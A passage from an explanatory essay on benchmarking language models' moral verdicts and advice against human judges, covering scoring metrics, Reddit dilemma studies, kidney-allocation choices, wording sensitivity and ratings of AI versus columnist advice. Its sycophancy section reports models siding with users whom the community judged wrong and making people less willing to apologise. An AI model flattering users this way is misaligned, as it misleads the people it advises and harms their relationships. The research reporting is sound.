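| All dilemmas | 0.25 | 0.26 |

The model that always gives the majority's verdict is 0.40 further from the human judges on the most divided dilemmas than on the clearest ones. On the most divided dilemmas, the OpenAI models had a distance of about 0.34, better than the majority-verdict model's 0.45, because their answers varied a little. Their overall averages are close to that model's 0.25, so they probably did slightly worse than it on the clearer dilemmas. The rise in distance mainly shows that the models gave one answer too consistently to match divided judges, so it is poor evidence that they understand divisive dilemmas less well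 than clear ones.

The coin toss has almost the same average distance. A distance of 0.25 could come from a model that identifies every majority correctly or from one whose answers don't depend on the dilemmas. You can distinguish the two only by breaking down the results by how much the human judges agreed.

### Scores for whole distributions

With two possible verdicts, this study's distance measure equals the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions. It is easy to interpret, but other measures penalise errors differently.

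Jensen-Shannon divergence compares each distribution with the average of the two. If P is the distribution of human verdicts, Q the model's, M their average and H the entropy in bits, then

JSD = H(M) − (H(P) + H(Q)) / 2

The measure is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. A gap of a given size counts for more near certainty, so a gap between 90% and 100% increases the measure more than one between 50% and 60%.

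Cross-entropy scores the model's distribution as a forecast of individual verdicts. The score is the sum of −p × ln(q) over all verdicts, where p is the share of people who give a verdict and q is the probability the model assigns to it. The lowest possible score is the entropy of the human verdicts, which is why the 100-dilemma example has a floor of 0.50. If the model assigns a verdict zero probability and even one person chooses it, the score is infinite.

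A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often people give each verdict. For example, among all the dilemmas where it gives "at fault" a probability of 60%, 60% of people's verdicts should be "at fault". The calibration gap is the average difference between the model's probability and the actual percentage of verdicts.

These measures disagree about four simple models in the 100-dilemma example, assuming that "at fault" is the popular verdict half the time:

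| What the model does | Matches the population majority | Matches a random person | Total variation | Jensen-Shannon | Cross-entropy | Calibration gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives the majority verdict | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.14 | Infinite | 0.25 |
| Answers in proportion to human views | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Gives the majority verdict in 75% of runs | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.56 | 0 |
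| Tosses a coin | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.69 | 0 |

The model that always gives the majority answer ranks first on accuracy, while the model that gives answers in proportion to the judges' votes ranks first on every distributional score. Both rankings are valid because the scores reward different things, and which score a developer should prefer is an ethical question.

Some of the other results are less reasonable. The coin toss beats a model that always picks the majority verdict on both Jensen-Shannon divergence and cross-entropy. Even if that model gave the majority verdict a probability of only 99%, its cross-entropy would be 1.16, far worse than the coin's 0.69. Calibration alone is even easier to satisfy, since the coin is perfectly calibrated and so is the model in the third row, which doesn't distinguish clear dilemmas from split ones.

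### A narrower range of reasons

The study of 1,618 dilemmas also compared people's and models' reasons for their verdicts. The researchers used a language model to extract the values mentioned, such as honesty or compassion, and sorted 3,783 expressions into 60 groups. Nine of the ten most common values were the same for people and models. But the top ten made up 81.6% of the mentions in the models' reasons and only 35.2% in people's. Autonomy alone made up 22.3% of the models' mentions, compared with 5.5% of people's.

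Part of this gap probably comes from comparing one writer with 32. A single person who explained the same verdict 32 times would also return to a few values. The study doesn't include that comparison, so it can't show whether a model's range of values is narrower than one person's or only narrower than a group's.

To widen the range, the team developed a prompting method called Dynamic Moral Profiling. It works as follows:

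1. Count how often each of the 60 values appears in people's reasons across the dataset.
2. Adjust these frequencies for each topic, using a Dirichlet distribution centred on the overall counts.
3. For each dilemma, draw as many value profiles as there are human verdicts. A profile holds a few values, with weights.
4. Give the model one profile per run and ask it to judge the dilemma accordingly.

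The average distance fell from the panel's 22 points to 8, a reported improvement of 64.3%. On the most divided dilemmas, it fell from 31 points to 5. The top ten values' share of mentions fell to 51.3%.

The method does more than add randomness, since coin tosses would have left the average at about 26 points. Profiles built from the six broad categories of moral foundations theory brought no improvement. But the 5-point figure is surprisingly low. If a model drew 32 answers at random in the exact proportions in which 32 people had split on a nearly even dilemma, it would still miss the split by about 7 points on average. The reported figure may be this low because errors in opposite directions canceled out in the averaging. The profiles also came from the same dataset used for the test, so the method still needs to be tested on new dilemmas.

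### Seven models on 10,826 posts

*Normative Evaluation of Large Language Models with Everyday Moral Dilemmas* (Sachdeva and van Nuenen, 2025) examines whether models agree with one another and with themselves, which distances between distributions don't show. Seven models judged 10,826 posts from r/AmItheAsshole using all five of the forum's labels. Six judged each post three times, and GPT-4 judged each post twice. The study used the verdict in each post's top-voted comment as the reference.

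| Model | "Not at fault" | "At fault" | Agreement with itself (alpha) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redditors | 76.4% | 17% | – |
| GPT-4 | 75% | 12.7% | 0.85 |
| Claude Haiku | 86.9% | 8.3% | 0.89 |
| PaLM 2 Bison | 88.1% | 7.3% | 0.65 |
| GPT-3.5 | 55.3% | 31.3% | 0.60 |
| Gemma 7B | 60.8% | 14.7% | 0.41 |
| Mistral 7B | 7.6% | 6.2% | 0.71 |
| Llama 2 7B | 1% | 79.2% | 0.37 |

These models date from 2023 and early 2024, and some of their habits are now mainly of historical interest. Llama 2 blamed nearly everyone. Mistral mostly answered that everyone or nobody was at fault, apparently because it took the forum's rude label literally and judged whether anybody deserved the insult.

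GPT-4 agreed most closely with the Redditors, with a low Krippendorff's alpha of 0.34. Raw agreement would be less informative than alpha here, because a program that always answered "not at fault" would match the reference on 76.4% of the posts but have an alpha of about −0.10.

GPT-4 agreed with itself much more than with the Redditors, so random variation in its answers explains little of its disagreement with them. The models also agreed more with themselves than with one another. Alpha was 0.31 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but only 0.13 between GPT-3.5 and Claude Haiku and 0.14 between GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 Bison.

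In one post, a woman with social anxiety was too embarrassed to ask a shop assistant for a morning-after pill, and her sister refused to do it for her. The seven models gave four different verdicts. Most models discussed whether people should face their fears, as if it didn't matter what the woman needed to buy. The top-voted comment called the refusal dangerously stupid because she needed a morning-after pill.

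Sachdeva and van Nuenen found that the models did better as a group. The more models chose a label, the larger the share of Redditors who had chosen it, with the steepest rise between three and five models. They conclude that an ensemble can approximate the Redditors' consensus. But the curve averages over many posts and doesn't show that the group's verdict was right more often than GPT-4's. In the study of 1,618 dilemmas, the panel of ten models was only 0.01 closer to people than the best single model (0.22 against 0.23).

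A similar pattern appeared within single models. When GPT-4 or one of the other larger models gave the same answer across repeated runs, more Redditors tended to agree as well. Inconsistent answers from a model may therefore help to identify divisive dilemmas, even if each answer sounds confident.

### Errors in one direction

An overall score counts blaming someone whom people cleared the same as clearing someone whom people blamed, though a person asking for advice might see a large difference. Li, Kang and De Bie (2025), in *Human-AI Moral Judgment Congruence on Real-World Scenarios*, counted the two errors separately on 847 highly rated posts from the forum, after removing contested ones. The forum had blamed the poster in 454 cases and cleared the poster in 393.

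This table's last column shows estimated agreement on a more typical sample, where the forum blames 18% of posters and clears 82%, roughly as in Sachdeva and van Nuenen's data.

| Model | Agreement when the forum blamed | Agreement when the forum cleared | Overall agreement | Estimate for a typical sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 68.5% | 87.0% | 77% | 84% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 69.2% | 86.3% | 77% | 83% |
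| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 73.8% | 74.8% | 74% | 75% |
| Qwen 3 | 55.9% | 84.7% | 69% | 80% |
| o4-mini | 50.9% | 89.3% | 69% | 82% |

OpenAI's o4-mini cleared about half of the posters whom the forum had blamed. This leniency puts it five points behind Gemini on the sample used by Li and colleagues. On a typical sample it would be seven or eight points ahead, because the forum would have blamed few of the posters.

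Excluding tied votes, the models' majority verdict differed from the forum's on 36.0% of the posts where the forum had blamed the author, but on only 9.9% of those where it hadn't. Li and colleagues call this a systematic leniency bias, though Gemini shows little of it. But if the same error rates held on 1,000 typical posts, the majority vote would clear about 65 posters whom the forum blamed and blame about 82 whom it cleared, so it would blame slightly more people than the forum does. The models may lean towards the more common verdict when they are unsure, which looks like leniency in a sample where more than half of the posters were judged at fault.

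The wording of the question may also have contributed. Li and colleagues asked whether the person had acted "like an asshole", and a model might answer no for someone it rates as mildly at fault. When the team translated the posts into Chinese, DeepSeek and Qwen blamed far fewer of the posters whom the forum had blamed, while Claude's verdicts were stable.

*ELEPHANT* (2025), a benchmark for flattery in advice, gives another example of how an average can hide such an error. In one comparison, GPT-4o had the highest accuracy on the forum's verdicts but often cleared posters whom the community had blamed. Gemini had the highest F1 but often blamed posters whom the community had cleared.

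### Community verdicts as a test of sycophancy

Researchers call a model sycophantic if it flatters users or sides with them too readily. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured this by giving 11 models 2,000 posts from people the forum had judged to be in the wrong. A language model then classified the replies. On average, the models affirmed the poster's actions in 51% of cases, which Cheng and colleagues compare with 0% for the human consensus.

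The 0% arises because the researchers included only posts where the community verdict went against the poster. Individual people would have sided with some of these posters. If the posts were like those in the 100-dilemma example, with the majority against the poster each time, a randomly chosen person would side with the poster in 25% of cases. The 51% would still be about twice that human rate.

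The same study makes a fairer comparison using 3,027 general requests for advice that also had replies written by people. The people affirmed the user's action in 39% of cases, and the models did so 48% more often. The choice of posts is therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect.

The researchers also tested whether such replies change what people intend to do. In one experiment, 800 participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who got a sycophantic version rated themselves about 25% more in the right than those who got a non-sycophantic one, and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

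Another test doesn't depend on one community verdict being correct. Researchers take a post whose author the forum cleared and pair it with a version told by the other person in the conflict. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) counts a model as morally sycophantic on a pair if it answers "not at fault" both times. This catches a model that sides with whoever is telling the story, even if its overall accuracy is good. However, a model that judges neither person to be at fault also gives those two answers. The second version may also add or omit facts that would change a careful judge's verdict.

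*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three small open models after each stage of training and found that sycophancy rose most when they learned to follow instructions from example answers. It used a combined ELEPHANT score, which measures how much a model validates users, avoids direct guidance and accepts their assumptions. The models scored 41% to 53% after their initial training on general text, and 75% to 84% after learning from example answers. Preference training, in which developers reward the answers that people like best, then changed the score by no more than four points in either direction. Many researchers have blamed this last stage for sycophancy, but changing it alone would probably not remove the problem, at least in models like these.

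### Choosing between kidney patients

Studies of kidney allocation complement the forum data because they record indecision as well as disagreement. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) gave language models the same choices between two patients that people had faced in earlier experiments.

In 14 of these choices, the patients differed in age, drinking habits or number of dependents. People chose the less popular patient 17.3% of the time. Each model answered the set 60 times and departed from its usual choice far less often, from 0.2% of the time for Llama 3.3 to 6.2% for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

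Dickerson and colleagues defend comparing one model's repeated answers with the answers of many people, arguing that this is the relevant comparison if many users consult the same system. That is reasonable for predicting the system's effects, but it doesn't show that models are unusually rigid, because Boerstler and colleagues found that a single person is also fairly consistent, even on contested pairs.

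The results on contested pairs are more informative. Dickerson and colleagues reused scenarios from the Boerstler experiments. The models matched people when one patient was better off on every attribute, but on several contested pairs most models chose the patient whom the human majority had rejected. The arithmetic of split votes can't explain these choices, because a model that always gave the majority's verdict would never make them. The models gave more weight than people did to the years of life gained and to criminal records, and less to time on the waiting list. However, the number of scenarios is small, and on one contested pair the majority was only 53%, so siding with the minority there means little.

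Some models also decided by a single attribute. Across all 28 pairings of eight patient profiles, two DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama always chose the one who rarely drank. People generally put age first, but they sometimes picked an older patient over a younger one who drank heavily and had had cancer.

When the researchers added the option of flipping a coin, people used it regularly, but the models hardly ever did. Replacing the coin flip with options such as "both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information" made little difference for most models. People who choose the coin aren't necessarily unsure. Hosseini suggests that they may not want to take responsibility for the choice, Fetzer (2026) reports in *Who gets the kidney?* for Penn State's news service.

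The team then trained four smaller models on 3,960 decisions by 132 people and tested them on 1,320 more decisions by the same people. Training raised the models' accuracy from 54–58% to 69–77%. A decision tree with a few yes-or-no rules about the patients reached 78%. No model could have come close to 100%, because the people disagreed with one another and the models had no information about who made each decision.

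After training with the coin option, the models did use it, but more than 60% of their coin flips were on decisions where the person hadn't flipped, and they missed more than 75% of the decisions where the person had. A perfectly calibrated model could produce similar figures, although Dickerson and colleagues take them as a sign of poor calibration. Suppose that for each pair, 20% of people flip a coin and the model flips in 20% of its runs. If nothing in the description indicates which people will flip, 80% of the model's flips will be for people who didn't, and it will miss 80% of those who did.

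### Small changes in wording

High agreement on clear cases can also come from recognising familiar kinds of sentences. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, followed up an earlier study in which GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios correlated with people's at 0.95. They changed a few words, or even a single letter, in 30 of the scenarios to give them very different meanings. For example, cutting off an elder's beard "to shame him" became cutting it off "to shave him".

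The researchers recruited 400 people in the United States and randomly assigned each to rate either the original or the reworded scenarios, from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). After they excluded those who failed an attention check, 374 remained. Four models rated both versions.

| Rater | Correlation with people, original | Correlation with people, reworded | Average change in rating |
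|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | – | 2.20 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.97 | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.99 | 0.64 | 1.18 |
| Centaur | 0.99 | 0.61 | 1.25 |

Centaur is a version of Llama trained on about 10 million human responses from psychology experiments, yet it did no better than Llama itself.

People rated closing an elevator door on an elderly neighbour at −2.36 and on an elderly mosquito at +1.22, while GPT-4o-mini rated them at −3.47 and −3.28. People approved of a campaign to release wrongfully convicted prisoners (+2.6) and disapproved of one to release rightfully convicted prisoners (−1.35), but GPT-4o-mini rated both at about +3.8.

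The 0.99 correlation on the original 30 scenarios is less impressive than it looks, because every scenario was plainly good or bad, with an average human rating of about 2 or more in either direction. A rater who gave every good action +1 and every bad one −1 would also have had a 0.99 correlation with the human ratings.

People also disagreed more about the reworded scenarios, with the standard deviation of their ratings rising from about 1.6 to 2.2 on average. But each version had nearly 190 raters, so the human averages were still precise enough to allow a correlation of about 0.99. The disagreement therefore can't explain why the correlation fell to between 0.46 and 0.64, and the models failed to respond to changes in meaning that people noticed.

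All four models are old, and current ones would probably notice the mosquito, but they may not reproduce human disagreement any better. The Decoder's *Making AI chatbots helpful weakens their ability to simulate human behavior* describes a large study in which the training that turns a language model into a helpful assistant made it worse at imitating people, and the effect grew with each generation of models.

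## From verdicts to advice: free text, reasons and ratings

People who ask a chatbot about a conflict usually get several paragraphs of advice rather than a verdict. For example, one listener to a Danish radio programme was expecting a baby and had to plan Christmas Eve. Her divorced parents each had a new partner, her boyfriend's parents were still together, and she wanted to visit a different one of the three households each year. Her boyfriend thought this was unfair because her side would get two years out of three. GPT-5 offered three possible schedules, explained what kind of fairness each one served, and said which it would recommend depending on what the couple cared about most. It also suggested how to raise the subject with her boyfriend.

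No part of that reply corresponds to "at fault" or "not at fault". Two people could agree that the boyfriend has a point and still give different advice, or give the same advice for different reasons. A reply can also contain a good suggestion, a bad one and one that is good only under certain conditions, and its tone may determine whether the reader listens. Researchers therefore have to choose which part of the reply to compare with people's advice.

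### Matching suggestions with a radio panel

Kostiuk, Enevoldsen and colleagues (2026), in *Naturalistic measure of social norms alignment*, compare the suggestions. Their material comes from *Sara og Monopolet*, a programme on the air since 2003, in which a panel of usually three guests discusses dilemmas sent in by listeners. The dataset has 3,023 dilemmas from 347 episodes. The comparison works as follows:

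1. Software transcribes the episodes, and a language model writes out each dilemma from the transcript.
2. Another language model lists the suggestions in the guests' discussion and marks each as advised or not advised. "Don't sign the paper" becomes "sign the paper", not advised. The average dilemma has 6.7 advised suggestions and 1.4 not advised.
3. The tested model receives the dilemma and a plain request for advice, with no sign that this is a test. The researchers extract its suggestions in the same way.
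4. Google's Gemma 3 compares the model's suggestions with the panel's. Two suggestions match if they involve the same actions in the same order, under the same conditions and with the same people. The reasons behind them don't count.

If A is the number of matched pairs on which the model and the panel take the same stance, and C is the number on which one advises what the other advises against, the two scores are

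stated agreement = A / (model's suggestions + panel's suggestions)

explicit agreement = A / (A + C)

Stated agreement can't reach 1 if suggestions match one to one. The number of matches is then at most the length of the shorter list, which is at most half of the two lists combined. The highest possible score is therefore one half, and a model reaches it only by making exactly the panel's suggestions and no others. Kostiuk and colleagues rank models by the average of the two scores, which has a maximum of 0.75 under the same assumption. (The formula counts pairs, so a vague suggestion that matched several of the panel's could push the score higher.)

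A few invented replies show how the average behaves when the panel has made eight suggestions:

| The model's reply | Stated | Explicit | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The panel's eight suggestions | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 8 suggestions, 4 shared with the panel | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.63 |
| 20 suggestions, 6 shared | 0.21 | 1.00 | 0.61 |
| 1 suggestion, shared | 0.11 | 1.00 | 0.56 |
| 8 suggestions, 3 shared and 1 that the panel advised against | 0.19 | 0.75 | 0.47 |

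The reply with 20 suggestions covers more of the panel's advice than the reply with eight, but it scores lower because 14 of its suggestions don't match anything the panel said. Some of those 14 may be good advice that the guests didn't think of. A reply consisting only of "talk to him about it" scores well whenever the panel gave the same advice. Contradicting the panel once lowers the score more than making a dozen irrelevant suggestions.

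### What a score of 0.57 means

Mistral Small, an open model with 24 billion parameters, came first with an average of 0.568. Gemma 3 (0.522), GPT-5 (0.521) and Gemini 3 Flash (0.516) were statistically indistinguishable, and Odin Large, from a Danish company, came last with 0.484. Kostiuk and colleagues note that Mistral Small gave shorter answers in vaguer language, such as "you could consider", while the larger Mistral model tended to produce long lists of instructions. They show that explicit agreement doesn't depend on the number of suggestions, but stated agreement clearly does. The ranking may therefore partly reflect how long and specific the answers were. In the invented example, the reply with a single safe suggestion would score 0.56, more than GPT-5.

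The paper's abstract mentions human responses, but the ranking includes only models, and there is no score for a person against the panel. Without one, 0.568 is hard to interpret. It doesn't mean that the model agreed with the panel 57% of the time, and nobody knows whether a fourth guest would have scored 0.45 or 0.70. The scores can be used to compare models on this measure, but not to judge how close any model's advice is to what Danes would give.

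The recordings might supply a baseline, since the software already separates the speakers. Researchers could score each guest's suggestions against those of the other two, and score the model against the same two guests. But the guests are not independent judges, because they talk together. Someone who agrees with a suggestion may just nod and add a different one, which would make the guests seem to agree less than they do. A guest may also be persuaded by another, or not voice an unpopular opinion. Asking people to write down their advice before hearing anyone else's would give a cleaner baseline.

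Pooling the guests' suggestions also works like the inclusive rule for moral content, because an idea enters the reference if even one guest mentions it. The reference doesn't record whether the other two liked it. If one guest recommends confronting a boss and another warns against it, the extraction must keep both stances or drop one, and either choice hides how the panel was divided.

The confidence intervals are narrow (0.559 to 0.576 for Mistral Small) because the resampling varied only the dilemmas and kept the same guests and matching model. Gemma 3 did the matching and was also one of the models tested, which might favour it, although human annotators found problems in only 4.2% of 1,095 checked pairs. Kostiuk and colleagues did not test whether the final scores agree with people's impressions of how similar two pieces of advice are.

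### The same verdict on different grounds

Checking whether suggestions match leaves out the reasons behind them. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026) asked people and models for both a verdict and the reasons for it. It used 500 short items from ETHICS, an older benchmark, with 100 from each of five areas, such as justice and duty. Three annotators from a pool of five judged each item. In three of the areas, they also chose their reasons from a fixed list that included harm, respect and keeping promises.

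Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 matched the majority verdict on 88.3% to 88.9% of the items. Pairs of annotators agreed with each other 88.1% of the time. This implies that a fourth annotator with similar views would match the majority between 88% and 93% of the time, depending on whether the disagreement is concentrated in a few items or spread over many. The models are at the lower end of that range.

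Annotators agreed much less on their reasons. Where they could choose several principles, the researchers measured agreement with Jaccard overlap, which divides the number of principles that two annotators both chose by the number that at least one of them chose. If one annotator ticks harm and respect and another ticks only harm, the overlap is 0.5.

| Grounds | Two annotators | Two leading models | An annotator and a model |
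|---|---|---|---|
| Principles, everyday wrongs (overlap) | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.35 |
| Principles, duties and excuses (overlap) | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| Main ground, duties and excuses (agreement) | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| Main ground, justice (agreement) | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.65 |

On items about duties and excuses, a model and a person agreed on the verdict but not on the main reason in at least a quarter of comparisons. This is a rough estimate from Machidon and colleagues' figures, as they don't count such cases directly. The seven tested models matched the majority verdict on 85% of these items on average, so they probably matched an individual annotator's verdict on about 80%. They gave the same main reason as the annotator only 54% of the time.

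The same subtraction for two annotators gives 88% minus 63%, also about a quarter, assuming they agreed on these verdicts as often as on the whole set. People also often reach the same conclusion for different reasons, so a difference in reasons alone doesn't show that a model is misaligned.

The stronger evidence is that the models differed from people in a consistent direction. In one item, a driver claims not to have to pay cash at a toll booth because the car is stolen. The annotators and models all rejected this excuse, but two of the three annotators marked it as irrelevant to the duty to pay, while all the models marked it as morally wrong. Across the excuse items, annotators chose "irrelevant" most often (38%), while the leading models chose "morally wrong" 57% of the time. The models also cited promise-keeping much less often than people did. These totals would be similar if each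 person and model had picked at random among several good reasons.

The difference may be smaller than it looks. Stealing a car is both wrong and irrelevant to the toll, but the form allowed only one main ground. Five annotators who share a Central European background could easily settle on a reading of "irrelevant" that another five might not adopt. The chosen grounds are also stated reasons, which may not describe what produced the verdict.

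In conversation, different reasons for the same verdict can lead people to act differently. Someone told that breaking a promise to their sister was disrespectful may apologise for being rude. If told instead that she had relied on the promise, they may try to make up for what she lost.

### People who rate advice also disagree

Another approach is to show people the advice and ask how good it is. This needs no reference answer, but it adds a second group of judges who disagree. The result still depends on the sample of raters and dilemmas, and now also on who wrote the human advice.

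Several studies have used *The Ethicist*, a *New York Times* column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) found that Americans rated GPT-4o's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas, and GPT-4o's lead did not extend to nuance. Earlier in the study, 501 people preferred GPT-3.5's explanations to those of other participants, again by a small margin.

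With 900 raters, it's unlikely that a few unusual people produced the result. But all the expert advice came from one columnist, so the study can't show how GPT-4o compares with ethicists in general.

*Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, a Wharton School study by Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), was more explicit about variation between raters. They took 20 dilemmas from the same column, all published after GPT-4's release, so the model couldn't have read Appiah's answers. They point out that some of the dilemmas Dillion and colleagues used may have been in GPT-4o's training data. They also gave GPT-4 one of Appiah's earlier replies to imitate, so that differences in style would matter less.

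In a pilot with 187 people invited or recruited, some raters saw one piece of advice at a time and scored its usefulness from 1 to 7, without being told who wrote it. The analysis used a mixed model, which in simplified form is

rating = average + lead of the AI + rater's generosity + dilemma's effect + remainder

The terms for the rater and the dilemma are random intercepts, which allow for some people giving higher ratings overall and some dilemmas attracting higher-rated advice, whoever wrote it. GPT-4's estimated lead over Appiah was 0.11 points, with an interval from −0.26 to 0.48. Meincke and colleagues describe the two sources as on par. The data make it unlikely that Appiah leads by more than about a quarter of a point, and are compatible with GPT-4 leading by almost half a point.

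Other raters saw both pieces of advice and chose GPT-4's as the more useful in 57% of cases. The preference was strongest among people recruited online (59.6%) and weakest among MBA students (51.3%). The panel of academics and clergy chose GPT-4's advice 55.5% of the time, but only 11 of them had this task, and the interval of about 34% to 75% is too wide to show whether experts share the public's preference.

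### What changes when people know the author

The main experiment had 642 participants, each with five of the 20 dilemmas. They were randomly assigned to one of three conditions.

| What participants had seen | Chose the AI |
|---|---|
| The dilemma only, with a choice between a human expert and an AI such as ChatGPT | 27.4% |
| Both pieces of advice, with the authors named | 46.8% |
| Both pieces of advice, with the authors hidden | 53.7% |

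Naming the authors reduced the AI's share by about seven points, although the advice was identical. Participants were randomly assigned to see the names or not, so this is good evidence that the label itself lowers people's opinion of AI advice. The rise from 27.4% to 46.8% is harder to interpret because the two groups answered different questions. Participants who saw only the dilemma said whose advice they would prefer to receive, while the others said which advice was more useful. Meincke and colleagues acknowledge that this difference may explain part of the rise.

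The random intercepts also show how much the choice depended on the dilemma. With the authors hidden, a typical participant would choose GPT-4 about 39% of the time on a dilemma one standard deviation below average and about 69% of the time on a dilemma one standard deviation above. Participants varied by a similar amount. Treating both dilemmas and participants as samples gives an interval of roughly 46% to 62% around the 53.7%, which is wide mostly because there were only 20 dilemmas. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that people would prefer GPT-4's advice on other letters sent to the column.

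A model with only a random intercept for each dilemma lets the level of preference vary, but treats the effect of reading the advice, or of learning who wrote it, as the same for every dilemma. The effect of reading the advice did vary. On four of the 20 dilemmas, including one about moving unattended beach gear, participants who had read the advice chose the AI less often than those who had not, by more than sampling error would explain. Appiah had given clear instructions on these four, while GPT-4 had been more abstract. Letting the effect vary between dilemmas would give a wider interval that better reflects the uncertainty about new dilemmas.

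In *A moral Turing test*, Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026) studied the label differently, by asking raters to guess the author. Thirty people and two versions of GPT-3.5 had answered 60 scenarios with a yes or no and a short justification. The scenarios included the footbridge problem, where pushing one person off a bridge would save five others. New participants then read a selection of these answers, guessed whether a person or an AI had written each one, and said whether they agreed with the decision and with the justification. They earned five cents for each correct guess.

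In the preprint *The Moral Turing Test* (Garcia, Qian and Palminteri, 2024), participants guessed whether a person or the AI had written each answer. They were right 64% of the time for the older version of GPT-3.5 and 71% for the newer one. They agreed more with people's answers on questions without moral content and more with the AI's on dilemmas like the footbridge, though the preference for the AI's answers was significant only for the newer version. Participants agreed less with answers they believed came from an AI, whoever had written them. This remained true when the researchers disguised the AI's answers by shortening them and adding typos.

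Garcia and colleagues call this an anti-AI bias, but participants may also have guessed that a machine wrote a justification because they found it cold or wrong. The guesses weren't assigned at random, so the data can't separate these two explanations. Only an experiment like the one at Wharton, which randomizes who sees the author's name, can isolate the effect of the label.

Their treatment of raters is also simpler. Each of the three groups had 76 or 77 raters and about 46 answers, and the t-tests compare averages across raters. The tests therefore account for how the results might vary with new raters, but not with new answers. If the three kinds of scenario were equally common and half the answers came from the AI, the preference for AI on the hardest dilemmas would depend on seven or eight AI-written answers per group.

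### Whether high ratings mean good advice

Raters in these studies read about someone else's problem, judged the advice immediately and never learned what happened next. Their ratings measure how good the advice seems, which could depend as much on the writing as on the content.

In an early comparison, *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) showed 286 Americans ten pairs of passages on why an act was or wasn't wrong. GPT-4 had written one passage in each pair, and the other was among the best answers from a class of 68 philosophy undergraduates. Participants, who didn't yet know that an AI was involved, rated GPT-4's reasoning higher on almost every quality, including virtue and trustworthiness. But one of the acts was robbing a stranger at gunpoint for drug money. Hardly anyone would dispute that this is wrong, so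 in that pair raters could only compare how well each passage explained why. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes GPT-4's apparent superiority to its style.

Reasons may also matter less to readers than one would hope. In *Justification optional*, an experiment with 1,269 participants, people accepted moral advice with reasons no more readily than advice without them, whether they believed the advice came from a chatbot or a human moral adviser. If raters respond in the same way, a high rating is weak evidence of a good argument.

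According to Knowledge at Wharton, Appiah attributes GPT-4's results to the AI's persuasiveness and to its having found a "cultural average". The second explanation is a form of the averaging advantage, and the 100-dilemma example shows how large that advantage could be. Suppose a model always advises in line with the popular verdict, while an equally good writer who is as typical as any other human judge gives advice based on their own view. Raters choose the advice that fits their own verdict, and choose at random if both pieces do or neither does.

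On a clear dilemma, the two advisers agree 90% of the time, and a coin flip then gives the model half the choices. When they disagree, 90% of raters side with the model. The model's share of all choices is therefore 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.54. On a split dilemma, where both percentages are 60%, its share is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.6, which is also 0.54. The share can't exceed about 56% on any dilemma with two possible verdicts.

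Raters would thus choose the model 54% of the time although it reasons no better than the human adviser. The blind preference at Wharton was 53.7%. The match is partly luck, since Appiah isn't a randomly chosen person and his readers judge more than the verdict. But a preference of this size can be explained without any special moral skill. We would also expect it if GPT-4 had just learned to imitate him. Terwiesch told Scientific American that the model had read many of Appiah's earlier columns and had learned "to pretend to be Dr. Appiah".

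Ratings still have some use, because advice that people find useless or insulting is unlikely to help them, and a model that scored two points below a columnist would have a problem. But highly rated advice can still do harm, because raters may reward replies that please them, like the sycophantic ones in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues. A better test would ask both the person who received the advice and the other person in the conflict how things were a few months later. Even then, people could disagree about whether a friendship that survived because one person stayed silent had turned out well.

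### Scoring against expert criteria

Rubrics replace the overall impression with a list of criteria. MoReBench, a 2025 benchmark, pairs 1,000 moral scenarios with more than 23,000 expert-written criteria for what good reasoning about each scenario should include or avoid. Two answers with opposite recommendations can both score well if each deals with the considerations that matter. This is a clear improvement over counting one side as wrong when a dilemma splits people 60 to 40.

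A typical rubric gives each criterion a weight in points, and a reply's score is the share of the total points it earns. For the Christmas dilemma, an expert might give 3 points for explaining that fairness between households conflicts with fairness between the two sides of the family, 2 for proposing a workable plan and 1 for considering the baby. A reply that explained the conflict and considered the baby but offered no plan would get 4 points out of 6. A reply that offered a plan and considered the baby but ignored the conflict would get 3. If another expert gave 3 points for the plan and 1 for the explanation, the first reply would get 2 points out of 5 and the second would get 4.

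With a rubric, the experts' disagreement shifts from the verdict to the criteria and their weights, where it is easier to overlook. Graders can also disagree about whether an answer meets a criterion, as the physicians in HealthBench did in more than a fifth of cases. Long answers tend to score better on a rubric, because they have more chances to meet a criterion and lose nothing for extra material unless the rubric penalises it. They tend to do worse on stated agreement, so the same long reply from GPT-5 could do badly against the radio panel and well against a rubric.

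Researchers can check for this by having several experts independently write rubrics for the same scenario, then scoring each expert's answer against the others' rubrics. The results would show how far experts agree on what matters and what score a competent person could expect. This method would also avoid the own-vote error, since no expert would be scored against their own rubric.

### Who notices what matters

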